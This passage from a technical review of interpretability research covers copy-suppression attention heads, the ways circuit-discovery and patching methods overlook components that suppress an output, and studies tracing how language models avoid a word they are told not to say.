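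They scored heads from several model families on how much each lowered the repeated token in random sequences and the correct name in the names task. Among heads that suppressed the right answer in both tasks, the two scores correlated strongly, and head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small ranked highest on each. The result shows that one general rule can make a head appear to have two specialised functions. Because the comparison excludes heads that suppress in only one of the tasks, it does not show that every anti-induction head is a copy-suppression head.

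The same error can occur in studies of avoidance. An instruction such as "do not write 'damn'" puts the word "damn" into the context. If earlier layers then predict "damn", a copy-suppression head might lower that prediction even if it received no information about the prohibition. A researcher who looked only at prompts with forbidden words could conclude that the head makes the model obey the instruction. Testing the head on ordinary text, or on prompts that mention "damn" without forbidding it, would help distinguish the two explanations.

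### Why does training produce these heads?

McDougall and colleagues explain what head 10.7 does much better than they explain why it exists. They offer three theories for its existence but call all of them speculative.

The first develops Wang and colleagues' hedging idea. Once a model is nearly certain of a token, more certainty barely lowers its loss if the token is right but raises it a lot if the token is wrong. A head that reduces extreme confidence could therefore lower the average loss. In support of this, 10.7 stands out among GPT-2 Small's heads for spreading probability over more tokens and for reducing overconfidence, which the researchers define by comparing the model's predicted probabilities with how often it is right. (The paper also reports that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident, which is hard to reconcile with the head reducing overconfidence.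 One of the two statements may have the sign reversed.) But lower confidence could be a side effect of suppressing copies and not the reason the head formed.

According to the second theory, early heads learn to copy words crudely because most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, and negative heads then form to correct the excess. The third theory applies to models like GPT-2 that use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. This creates a bias towards repeating the current token, which a negative head could cancel. That bias can't be the whole explanation, since McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in the Pythia models, which use separate vectors.

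They suggested looking at saved copies of a model from different points in training to see whether suppression forms along with copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) did this in *Copying Before Suppression* for Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three models fell below chance on the names task. At the low point, after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the smallest model preferred "Mary" to "John" in only 31.7% of sentences. Some of its heads were already copying the repeated name.

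The fully trained 160-million-parameter model contains a head, 8.9, that attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. One might have expected to find a head like this in GPT-2 Small, because it suppresses the wrong name. At the model's low point in training, head 8.9 gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention. A thousand steps later it gave 85%, and the model was recovering.

Dahiya and Blondin then put the head's fully trained weights into the model at its low point, leaving everything else unchanged. The average logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, 35% of the way to its value at the end of training. In the two larger models, transplanting the corresponding heads closed 68% and 41% of the gap. This is good evidence that the head's weights themselves contain a useful suppressing mechanism, especially since the transplant made the model favour the correct name on average.

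The order of events fits the theory that suppression corrects crude copying. The overconfidence theory fits less well, at least on these sentences, because the smallest model gave "John" an average probability of only 2.4% at the low point. But Dahiya and Blondin say they cannot explain why copying came first. Suppression may become useful only when there is something to suppress, or the training data may happen to favour that order. To settle this, researchers would need to change how copying develops during training and see whether suppression changes too.

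*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, a 2025 study of much smaller models that learn to sort lists, instead found copy-suppressing heads that work in parallel with the copying heads. A suppressing head in that position has no access to the copying heads' output, so it is hard to see it as correcting an error they have just made. The study describes its role as slightly adjusting the main copying head, which is closer to the calibration theory. These heads may form for more than one reason.

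### Suppression in larger models

The evidence for copy suppression gets weaker as models get larger. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that stood out most clearly in the weight test for attention were among the three that pushed hardest against the right name in the names task. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in Pythia models with up to about 6 billion parameters. They also found some in Meta's 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, but these heads had much smaller direct effects. On the names task, the Llama-2 models showed no clear division between heads that raise the right name and heads that lower it.

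McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread the work across more of them. If so, the role of head 10.7 may be clear partly because GPT-2 Small is small. Copy suppression would then be easier to localise in a small model than in a large one, even though the missing word is just as easy to name in both. However, their account of the mechanism comes from GPT-2 Small, and they say they do not understand the larger models as well.

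Researchers have also looked for individual neurons that suppress tokens. *Structural Inference*, a 2025 paper on small language models, describes the usual definition, which is based on a neuron's direct effect on every token's logit. In a suppression neuron, most of these effects are small and the few extreme ones are mainly negative, whereas in a prediction neuron the extreme ones are mainly positive. Researchers can use this method to find suppressing components without choosing a behaviour or guessing a missing word. It shows which tokens' logits a neuron can lower, but researchers still have to find out when the neuron is active and whether it changes what the model writes.

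More recent studies of negation use larger models and come closer to testing avoidance. Adding "not" to a question can make the original answer wrong, so the model has to withhold it and give another. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested five attention heads in Google's Gemma 3 12B that seemed to suppress the original answer. Replacing the heads' outputs with their values from the question without "not" shifted a normalised measure of the model's preference towards the original answer by 21.4%, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads from the same layers. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the shift was 29.5%, compared with 12.0% for random heads.

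Head 31.13, one of the five, resembles a copy-suppression head in that part of its effect comes from attending to the answer's own tokens. Undoing that part raised the log probability of the original answer by 0.129, making the answer about 14% more likely. A researcher can therefore find this suppression, but no head in this study has a role nearly as clear as that of head 10.7, and the five together account for less than half of the shift.

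The rest may not be suppression. *How Language Models Process Negation*, another 2026 study, examined separately whether attention in the middle layers promotes the new answer and whether it suppresses the old one, and found that it does both. When the negated term was "Europe", some attention outputs suppressed "europe", "european" and "Europeans", related words much like those that head 10.7 suppresses. But promotion was more common, and the study concludes that constructing the new answer is more central. When a model avoids an answer mainly by constructing another, researchers may learn more by tracing the answer it gives than by searching for what suppressed the one it withheld.

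## Why do standard tests overlook components that suppress?

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are useful for checking localisation methods because researchers already know that both lower the score of the right name in GPT-2 Small. A method that searches for the heads involved in the names task should find them, but several standard methods do not. Sometimes the score barely reflects a suppressor's effect. In other cases the method measures the effect correctly but then discards the head. In both cases the test misses a cause that exists, which is one of the possible reasons given earlier why avoidance behaviours seem hard to localise.

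### Probabilities with no room to fall

Zhang and Nanda checked whether activation patching would recover the known heads. They made each comparison prompt by replacing the second "John" in a names-task sentence with "Mary", which changes the right answer to "John". They then copied one head's output at a time from the original run into the comparison run and measured the change in the probability of "Mary". They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads.

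In the comparison run, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.03. A probability can't go below zero, so no suppressor could score lower than −0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so the cut-off, two standard deviations below the mean, was −0.027. To reach it, a suppressor had to reduce the probability of "Mary" from 0.03 to 0.003. Head 11.10 removed almost three quarters of the available probability, but the test missed it because its score was only −0.022.

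The same can happen to any suppressor. The table shows how a token's probability changes when one component adds 2 to its logit and when another subtracts 2, with all other logits unchanged.

| Starting probability | Change after adding 2 | Change after subtracting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | +0.026 | −0.156 |
| 0.5 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0.03 | +0.156 | −0.026 |
| 0.0005 | +0.003 | −0.0004 |

Ablating heads on the original prompt does not help find suppressors if the model is already confident of the right answer, "Mary". Removing a suppressor raises the answer's logit, but when the probability is already 0.97, it rises by only 0.026. Removing an equally strong promoter lowers it by 0.156, so the promoter looks six times as important. Probability can therefore understate the effect of a head that suppresses the right answer.

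Zhang and Nanda confirmed the explanation by replacing all three names in the comparison prompt with unrelated ones, which further reduced the average probability of the original answer, to 0.0005. Scoring by probability now missed both negative heads, while scoring by logit difference found both because a logit has no lower limit. For this reason, they generally advise against using probability. KL divergence also found both heads in the original version of the experiment.

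Another remedy is to disturb the prompt less thoroughly. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the vector for the second "John" instead of swapping the name, "Mary" kept a probability of 0.13, and the probability score detected both heads. But the noise caused other errors. The name movers normally give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention, but with the noise they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". The test also marked head 0.10 as harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps with the task. Changing the score seems safer.

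Patching can also miss heads that promote an output if the prompts are poorly chosen, just as it can miss suppressors if the score is. With the name swap and the logit difference, it found both negative heads but only one of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first two names instead of the third, almost every version of the test found all three name movers.

The floor should also be less of a problem for avoidance behaviours than for the names task, where heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress an answer that the model gives anyway. A component that stops a model from writing "damn" suppresses a word that would otherwise be likely. A researcher can therefore copy the component's activation into a run where "damn" has a probability of 0.88, which can fall a long way. The floor becomes a problem again if the researcher averages over prompts on which the model would hardly ever have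 written "damn".

### Searching for a circuit that does too well

Patching heads one at a time does not show how they connect. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that performs a task largely by itself. They treat the model as a graph in which each edge is a route from one component to another. GPT-2 Small has 32,923 edges in their version. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, doing the following for each edge:

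1. It replaces whatever passes along the edge with the value from a comparison prompt.
2. It measures how much worse the output becomes.
3. If the output worsens by less than a chosen threshold, it deletes the edge for good.

Whether deleting an edge makes the output worse depends on the score. If the aim is to maximise the logit difference, the best circuit is the one that puts the logit for "Mary" furthest above the logit for "John". Deleting an edge through which a head lowers the "Mary" logit then improves the score, so ACDC deletes that edge whatever the threshold. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC to maximise the logit difference, it did not recover the negative name movers at any threshold.

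This is consistent with Zhang and Nanda's result, in which they found both heads using the logit difference, because the two methods use that number differently. Suppose that removing one head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.5, and that removing another raises it to 4.5. A researcher who looks for large effects of either sign will notice both heads. A search that maximises the logit difference will discard the second head, because removing it increases the difference.

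A search of this kind can end with a circuit that performs the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. The full model had a logit difference of 4.11 on Conmy and colleagues' prompts, and some of the smaller circuits exceeded 15.

Their comparison with two other methods also suggests that maximising causes the problem. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep by optimising a score, much as ACDC does. Head importance scoring ranks components by the estimated size of their effect and ignores its sign. The table shows how well each method recovered the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

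| Method | Using KL divergence | Using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Head importance scoring | 0.789 | 0.836 |

Both optimising methods did worse with the logit difference, while the method that ignores sign did slightly better. These results are only suggestive, because the figures cover the whole circuit, not just its negative heads, and the pattern did not hold on every task.

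One possible fix is to search for a circuit that matches the model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but Conmy and colleagues found this unstable. They had seen a circuit's logit difference range from 1.5 to 5.0 within one run, so it could be well below the model's or above it. Deleting a promoting head brings the circuit closer to the target at 5.0, while deleting a suppressing head does so at 1.5, so which heads survive depends on the order in which the search reaches them. They also tried keeping any edge whose removal changed the logit difference a lot in either direction. This should protect suppressors, but on the names task it recovered the circuit even less well than maximising the logit difference did.

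By default, ACDC minimises the KL divergence from the full model, so a large change in the probabilities counts as damage whichever way they move. Even so, it missed both negative name movers at a threshold of 0.0575. The nine heads it found were all among the 26 in the hand-found circuit and were together sufficient for the task. At 0.00398 it found both negative name movers, but it kept 443 edges, including some to heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that Wang and colleagues had not identified.

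Part of the reason may be that, when the model is confident, KL divergence also rises less after removing a suppressing head than after removing an equally strong promoting one. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. Removing a head that adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" lowers its probability to 0.77, and the divergence is 0.059. Removing a head that subtracts 1 raises the probability to 0.96, and the divergence is 0.035. With any threshold between these values, the test keeps the promoting head and deletes the suppressing one. Conmy and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and they leave finding negative components at higher thresholds to future work.

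The extra heads may be ones that Wang and colleagues missed, rather than mistakes by ACDC. Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits found by hand probably contain unnecessary edges and omit some important ones. But a researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour would have no hand-found circuit to compare against, and would have to pick two suppressors out of a graph with hundreds of edges.

Negative components can also make a crude intervention look better than a careful one. In their induction experiments, Conmy and colleagues replaced deleted activations with either zeros or values from another prompt. Zeros should be more destructive, yet all three methods generally found circuits with lower loss when zeros were used. One explanation they suggest is that zeros especially disrupt the negative components, which improves performance.

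### Effects that cancel

Testing every edge separately requires a run of the model for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

estimated effect = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the comparison prompt) · gradient of the score

*AtP* (2024) found that this shortcut misses some important components because their large positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and a later suppressor responds by subtracting 2.9. The head's net effect is 0.1. A 5% error in estimating either part is larger than that, so the estimated effect could easily be zero, and the head would then be left off the shortlist for closer testing.

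The remedy in the paper is dropout on the backward pass, which means leaving out parts of the gradient calculation at random. If the calculation happens to leave out the suppressor's response, the effect of 3 becomes visible. Whether a head with a net effect of 0.1 deserves attention depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict what happens when the head is removed can ignore it, but someone who wants to know how the model balances copying against suppression cannot. (Direct logit attribution avoids this problem because it ignores indirect effects, which is also why it misses an important component in refusal.)

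Effects can also cancel across prompts. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) re-estimated every edge's effect on each of ten samples of the data. In GPT-2 Small on the names task, 9.1% of edges had a positive effect in some samples and a negative effect in others. The figure was 6.5% for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. They suggest that these edges may have noisy scores. Some might instead belong to components that help on certain prompts and hurt on others, as head 10.7 does on ordinary text.

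The third place where cancellation causes trouble is in judging a finished circuit. Researchers usually do this with a measure called faithfulness, where "all replaced" means that every component has its value from the comparison prompt:

faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference − logit difference with all replaced) / (model's logit difference − logit difference with all replaced)

A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, point out that researchers have used this one measure for two different purposes. Some want the components that help with a task, while others want every component with a strong effect, including those that hurt. The benchmark therefore has two scores, each calculated from circuits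 of many sizes, starting with 0.1% of the model's edges:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness across sizes. Higher is better, so it favours methods that find helpful components.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between faithfulness and 1. Lower is better, so a circuit loses as much for outperforming the model as for underperforming it by the same amount.

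Suppose a model has a head A that adds 4 to the logit difference, a head B that adds 2, and a suppressor, head C, that subtracts 2. The logit difference is 4 in the full model and 0 when every component is replaced.

| Circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 |

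The circuit without the suppressor scores better on CPR. It scores worse on CMD, as it should, but A alone gets a perfect CMD score because the effects of leaving out B and C cancel. Testing circuits of many sizes makes such coincidences less likely to dominate the average, but a low CMD still doesn't prove that a method has found the suppressors. A more recent paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), reports CMD for an attribution method tested on Llama 3.1, so its results need the same caution.

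A method also has to decide which edges to add to the circuit first. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) had already noted that choosing the edges with the highest positive scores gives a better-performing circuit but leaves out components that matter because of their negative effect. The benchmark therefore ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. Nikankin and colleagues found that ranking by absolute score can include too many negative edges. They reserved part of the circuit for positive edges and replaced the usual edge-by-edge selection with one that optimises the whole set. Together these changes improved CMD in four of six combinations of model and task, though only slightly (from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for GPT-2 Small on the names task). The best share to reserve varied by model and task.

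They also tried removing the edges with unstable signs. The table shows the results on the names task, using their validation data.

| Model | CPR before | CPR after | CMD before | CMD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2 | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |

Filtering out the unstable edges improved the circuits' performance in all three models, but in two of them it also made the circuits resemble the full model less. In Qwen-2.5, the distance between the circuit and the model grew more than tenfold. Removing pure noise should not have increased the distance this much, so some of the unstable edges probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Since performance rose without them, part of that contribution may have been suppression.

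On the names task, current methods otherwise score very well. In an open competition on hidden test data, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the best CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 Small, 0.01 for Qwen-2.5, 0.03 for Gemma-2 and 0.01 for Llama 3.1, compared with around 0.7 for random circuits. The best CMD for Llama 3.1 was higher, at 0.18, on the more difficult half of a set of school science questions.

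Scores have improved more clearly on CPR than on CMD. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) developed a method called GIM that averaged a CPR of 2.13 over eleven combinations of model and task, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method they could run on all of them. The two methods scored about the same on CMD. They suggest that GIM is better at telling positive effects from negative ones, which would not show up in CMD because CMD's ranking ignores the sign.

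A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. On the names task, GIM scored 2.24 for GPT-2 Small and 3.54 for Gemma-2, so its circuits preferred the right name two to three and a half times as strongly as the full models did, averaged over sizes. The simplest explanation is that the circuits leave out components that work against the right answer, though other interactions between components could contribute. If so, Gemma-2, which at 2 billion parameters is far larger than GPT-2 Small, contains a lot of suppression. That would fit McDougall and colleagues' suggestion that larger models spread suppression across more heads.

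Every task in the benchmark requires the model to produce a particular right answer, whether a name, a sum or the letter of an option, and none requires it to withhold something. The scores measure how well methods cope with suppression inside behaviours that produce an output, but they don't show how the same methods would do on swearing or refusal.

### When other components compensate

Another weakness of ablation is that the rest of the model responds to it, which researchers call self-repair. Copy suppression is one source of self-repair, because a head that lowers whatever earlier heads have copied has nothing to lower once those heads are ablated. If a copying head adds 4 to the logit of "Mary" and a suppressor removes half of whatever has been copied, ablating the copying head lowers the logit by only 2.

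| Removed | Copying head adds | Suppressor adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| The suppressor | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The copying head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the copying head lowers the logit by only 2, although the head was contributing 4, so ablation makes it look half as important as it is. Removing the suppressor normally changes the logit by 2, but it changes nothing if the copying head is already gone. A researcher who had ablated the copying head first would conclude that the suppressor does nothing.

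McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in the names task to copy suppression. They also found that suppressors compensate for each other, with head 11.10 partly replacing head 10.7 when they ablated 10.7. This makes sense if both heads respond to the same prediction, because without 10.7 the logit of "Mary" is higher by layer 11, which leaves more for 11.10 to suppress. Ablating 10.7 alone therefore understates its effect.

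The other 61% must come from something else, possibly backup heads or the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream before a component reads it. If a researcher removes a component that contributed a lot to the size of the stream, the rescaling magnifies everything that remains. Edin and colleagues credit this discovery to Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). Rescaling happens whether a component promotes or suppresses an output, so it can hide the importance of both kinds.

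Self-repair also occurs outside the names task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall, such as completing a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This surprised them because the models were trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training and would be an obvious way to teach it to cope with damage. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of whichever token is currently most likely. These layers could produce self-repair in the same way as copy suppression, because they would suppress a token less once it had lost some of its support.

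More encouragingly for localisation, they found that ablating a layer typically affected only a few later layers. A researcher who suspects self-repair may therefore not have to search the whole model for whatever is compensating.

Edin and colleagues identified another form of self-repair that happens inside a single attention head. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so taking attention away from one token gives it to others. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that each supply a value of 1, and ignores a third that supplies 0. Its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If a researcher blocks attention to the first token, all the attention moves to the second, and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if the researcher blocks attention to both.

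They also show why gradients fail here. Let sⱼ be the attention weight on token j, and let gⱼ be how strongly the output depends on that weight. The effect of slightly raising the score that determines the weight is

effect = sⱼ × sum over all other tokens k of sₖ × (gⱼ − gₖ)

If every token that receives much attention supplies similar information, the differences in brackets are close to zero, and so is the whole expression. Attention can therefore score near zero even when it is essential to the answer. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset. This could easily affect a suppressing head. For example, if a user has asked twice for "damn" not to appear, a head might read the prohibition from either mention, and neither would seem to matter.

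GIM deals with this by calculating the gradient as if the head's attention were spread more evenly, which brings in tokens that supply different information and stops the differences from vanishing. It also treats the normalisation step as fixed, so that rescaling can't mask a component's contribution. In tests on real models, the adjusted gradient estimated the effect of removing the two largest attention scores together more accurately than the ordinary gradient did. The method assumes that every intervention disturbs all the interacting scores at once. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive and say it may fail for some inputs and models. If an intervention would change only one score, the small individual effect is correct.

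Almost all of this evidence comes from behaviours that produce an output, such as naming a person, recalling a fact or classifying a text. Self-repair distorts the study of those behaviours too, so it can't by itself explain why avoidance would be harder to localise. But it affects how researchers should test a suppressor. Head 11.10 takes over part of the work of head 10.7 when 10.7 is ablated, so the two need to be ablated together as well as separately. Both heads respond to what the name movers have copied, so the name movers must stay active during the test.

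## What happens inside a model that is told not to say a word?

When a user forbids a word, a researcher knows which token to trace before running the model. If avoidance is hard to localise only because researchers don't know which token to trace, a model that avoids saying "Paris" when asked for the capital of France should be about as easy to study as one that says it.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested bans on single words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each of the 2,500 prompts has one natural one-word answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___". Every prompt has two versions, identical except that the second forbids the expected word. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in total.

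### Predicting when the ban fails

Rana's main measure, P0, is the probability that the model's first word is the expected one when there is no ban. It adds the probabilities of different capitalisations of the word but excludes longer words, so "Parisian" does not count as "Paris". P1 is the same probability with the ban in the prompt, and P0 − P1 is the drop the ban causes.

The more likely the word was to begin with, the more often the model says it despite the ban. Rana fitted this curve to the share of answers that contain the forbidden word:

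violation rate = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

- At P0 = 0.1, this gives σ(−2.67), or about 6%.
- At P0 = 0.9, it gives σ(−0.47), or about 39%.

The curve fits the averages of five groups of prompts closely (R² = 0.93), but it predicts single answers much less well (pseudo-R² = 0.165). Prompts with the same P0 can have very different outcomes, so something besides P0 must also affect whether the ban works.

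Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's answer contained the forbidden word when the model always chose its most likely next token. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes. The table shows the average drop for prompts at each end of the range.

| P0 | Drop in successes | Drop in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Below 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.41 |

Part of the gap is circular, as Rana acknowledges, because a prompt counts as a failure only if P1 is high. This also almost fully explains the negative drop in the bottom row, though Rana disagrees, because a word that starts below 0.2 and ends up as the model's top answer has almost certainly become more likely. The existence of such prompts (62 of 1,004) is more informative. Across the whole dataset, the ban made the word more likely in about 16% of prompts (27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes), so naming a word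 to forbid it can backfire but usually doesn't.

### Where successes and failures diverge

Rana used three methods to find where in the model the ban takes effect. The first was the logit lens. In all cases the forbidden word's probability stays near zero until about layer 21. For prompts with a P0 of at least 0.8 and no ban, it then climbs to 0.94 in the prompts that will fail and 0.93 in those that will succeed. With the ban, it still reaches 0.86 in failures, while in successes it peaks around layer 25 and falls to 0.22. (This is a smaller fall than the drop of 0.90 above, probably because the lens tracks only the word's first token, which other words can share.)

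The divergence therefore appears in layers 22 to 27. But the lens can be hard to read in earlier layers, so a flat line up to layer 21 does not prove that nothing relevant happens there.

The second method, direct logit attribution, measured the contributions from layer 27 to the forbidden word's logit with the ban in place, again for prompts with a high P0.

| | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | +9.66 | −1.18 |
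| Failures | +12.43 | −0.78 |

Attention lowers the forbidden word's logit, and lowers it more in successes than in failures. But the gap between successes and failures is 0.40 for attention and 2.77 for the MLP, which raises the word's logit in both. Most of the difference at this layer therefore comes from the MLP promoting the word less in successes. A researcher who looked only for negative contributions would miss this, and direct logit attribution cannot show what caused it. Rana also traced the forbidden word's logit alone instead of its difference from the chosen word's logit, so some of the 2.77 could come from a change that affects many words equally.

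The third method was activation patching. Rana used 250 prompts spread across the range of P0, half of which were failures. Rana ran each prompt with the ban and replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from the run without the ban, patching after one layer at a time. The table shows the largest change in the forbidden word's probability within each group of layers.

| Patched after layer | 0–17 | 18–19 | 20–23 | 24–25 | 26–27 |
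|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | Under 0.01 | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.38 |
| Failures | Under 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.14 |

When the model successfully avoids the banned word, undoing the ban's effect on the residual stream brings the word back. When the model outputs the word despite the ban, undoing that effect makes the word less likely, because the ban had, on average, raised the word's probability in this sample.

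Rana concludes that layers 20 to 27 carry the effect, but the figures for successes can be read more narrowly. Replacing the whole stream after the last layer must give the same output as the run without the ban, so +0.38 is the ban's total effect. The same replacement after layer 25 recovers at most 0.07 of it. The last two layers must therefore reimpose most of the suppression, which they can do only if their attention heads read the ban from earlier in the prompt. But in failures, the full effect is already in the stream by layer 24. The boost from naming the word may enter the stream before the suppression does.

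Replacing the attention output of any single layer changed the probability by no more than 0.10. Layers 26 and 27 might both read the ban, so that either can compensate for a patch to the other, as in the earlier example with two inhibitors. The heads could also weaken the MLP's push, which would fit the attribution figures. Rana patched each layer separately and did not patch individual heads or neurons, so the experiment tests neither idea.

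### An explanation that fits successes too

The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the "Do not" in front of it in 89.6% of failures. It also did so in 92.6% of successes, so this pattern cannot be what makes the ban fail.

The first version of Rana's paper did not report how often its proposed signs of failure also appeared when the model succeeded. It also had errors in the P0 calculation, the logit lens and the patching. Rana listed these errors in the revised version and reran every experiment. The public code and data make the new results easier to trust, but the results still come from one author testing one model on one-word answers.

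The comparison could also have missed differences between successes and failures in a few specialised heads. Rana averaged attention over every head and layer, and the forbidden word received only about 1% of it, so such differences might not have noticeably changed the average.

### Thirty-five components in Llama-2

In an earlier study, *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023; a different team from the one that traced the names task) did look at individual heads. They asked Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat to complete facts such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", and compared prompts that forbade the right answer, "California", with prompts that forbade a wrong one, such as "Florida". Both contain a ban, so the comparison isolates the effect of forbidding this particular answer better than Rana's does. On average, forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than a thousandfold.

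Researchers divided a Llama-2 model into 1,057 components, namely the attention heads, the MLPs and the initial token vector. They then copied each component's direct contribution from runs that forbade the right answer into runs that forbade a wrong one. The 35 components with the largest effects, 28 heads and 7 MLPs, were together enough to reproduce the full suppression of the right answer. The number was similar in larger versions of Llama-2, with 36 components in the 13-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter model. This counts against the earlier suggestion that larger models spread suppression across more heads.

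These 35 components are about 3% of the model's total. The names-task circuit in GPT-2 Small contains 26 of 144 heads, or about 18%, although that count includes heads that act only through other heads, which the Llama-2 list leaves out. On these rough figures, avoiding a forbidden word does not look more spread out across the model than producing a name.

Explaining what the components do was much harder. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the other heads. But individual heads varied widely: the top head gave it 57%, while another of the 28 gave it 0.04%. Wang and colleagues made what they call a moderate amount of effort but could not fully explain what determines where even one suppressing head attends.

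The researchers did find that some of these heads make mistakes that copy suppression would predict. In a prompt that forbade only the word "floor", the model completed the Golden Gate Bridge sentence with "California" 96.3% of the time. When they described the assistant as being "from California", the figure fell to 17.7%. Replacing the outputs of the top three suppressing heads and top four MLPs with their values from the original prompt raised it to 94.3%. These components therefore pass the strong test of bringing the missing word back, but the prompt had only mentioned that word, not forbidden it.

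The dataset is also limited to facts for which the ban cut the odds of the right answer at least a hundredfold, so the study shows how successful bans work but provides little evidence about why others fail.

### Two white bears

People who try not to think of a white bear often think of it more, and two studies looked for a similar effect in language models.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine models prompts that said "Do not mention" a word, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They report that the forbidden word became more likely immediately after the ban, an effect they call ironic rebound. Their baseline was the word's average probability after the longest stretches of text, where they assume the ban's effect has worn off. However, models tend to repeat recent words, so a word could show rebound just because the prompt had mentioned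 it recently.

They then disabled attention heads one at a time in a single model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13 of 32, and the strongest amplifying heads in layers 12 to 17. They attribute at least 80% of the rebound to 15 to 20 heads. Because they tested the heads separately, self-repair could distort that share. The amplifying heads might also promote any word the prompt mentions, forbidden or not.

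*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) measures how strongly a model represents a forbidden concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 16, for example, the average probe score was 0.90 for prompts that asked for the concept, 0.83 for prompts that forbade it and 0.26 for prompts that left it out.

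Those scores come from the positions most closely associated with the concept, so they could partly reflect the presence of its name in the prompt. When the probes read only the last position, the effect of the ban peaked in layers 1 to 4 and then faded. Bans that described the concept without naming it also raised the scores in this model and two others, so the scores don't depend on the exact word. However, a description of a white bear still puts the idea of one into the prompt.

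The evidence that forbidden concepts leak into what the model writes is weaker. Text written under a ban was slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than text from prompts that left it out (0.285 against 0.273 on a similarity scale), but text written under a ban on an unrelated concept was closer still, at 0.297. The study also reports that no answers under a ban mentioned the concept explicitly. This may only reflect the researchers' decision to exclude answers that did, since 33 of 408 are missing from that condition.

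Much of the apparent disagreement between the white bear studies and Rana's comes from what each compared the ban with.

| Study | Comparison | Finding | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rana | No ban or mention | The ban made the word more likely in about 16% of prompts | Divergence in 22–27 of 28 |
| Mann and colleagues | The same ban, much earlier in the text | The word was usually more likely soon after the ban | Amplifying heads in 12–17 of 32 |
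| Ramnauth and Scassellati | No mention, or a request for the concept | The concept was easier to detect than with no mention, but usually harder than with a request | Detectable in most layers |

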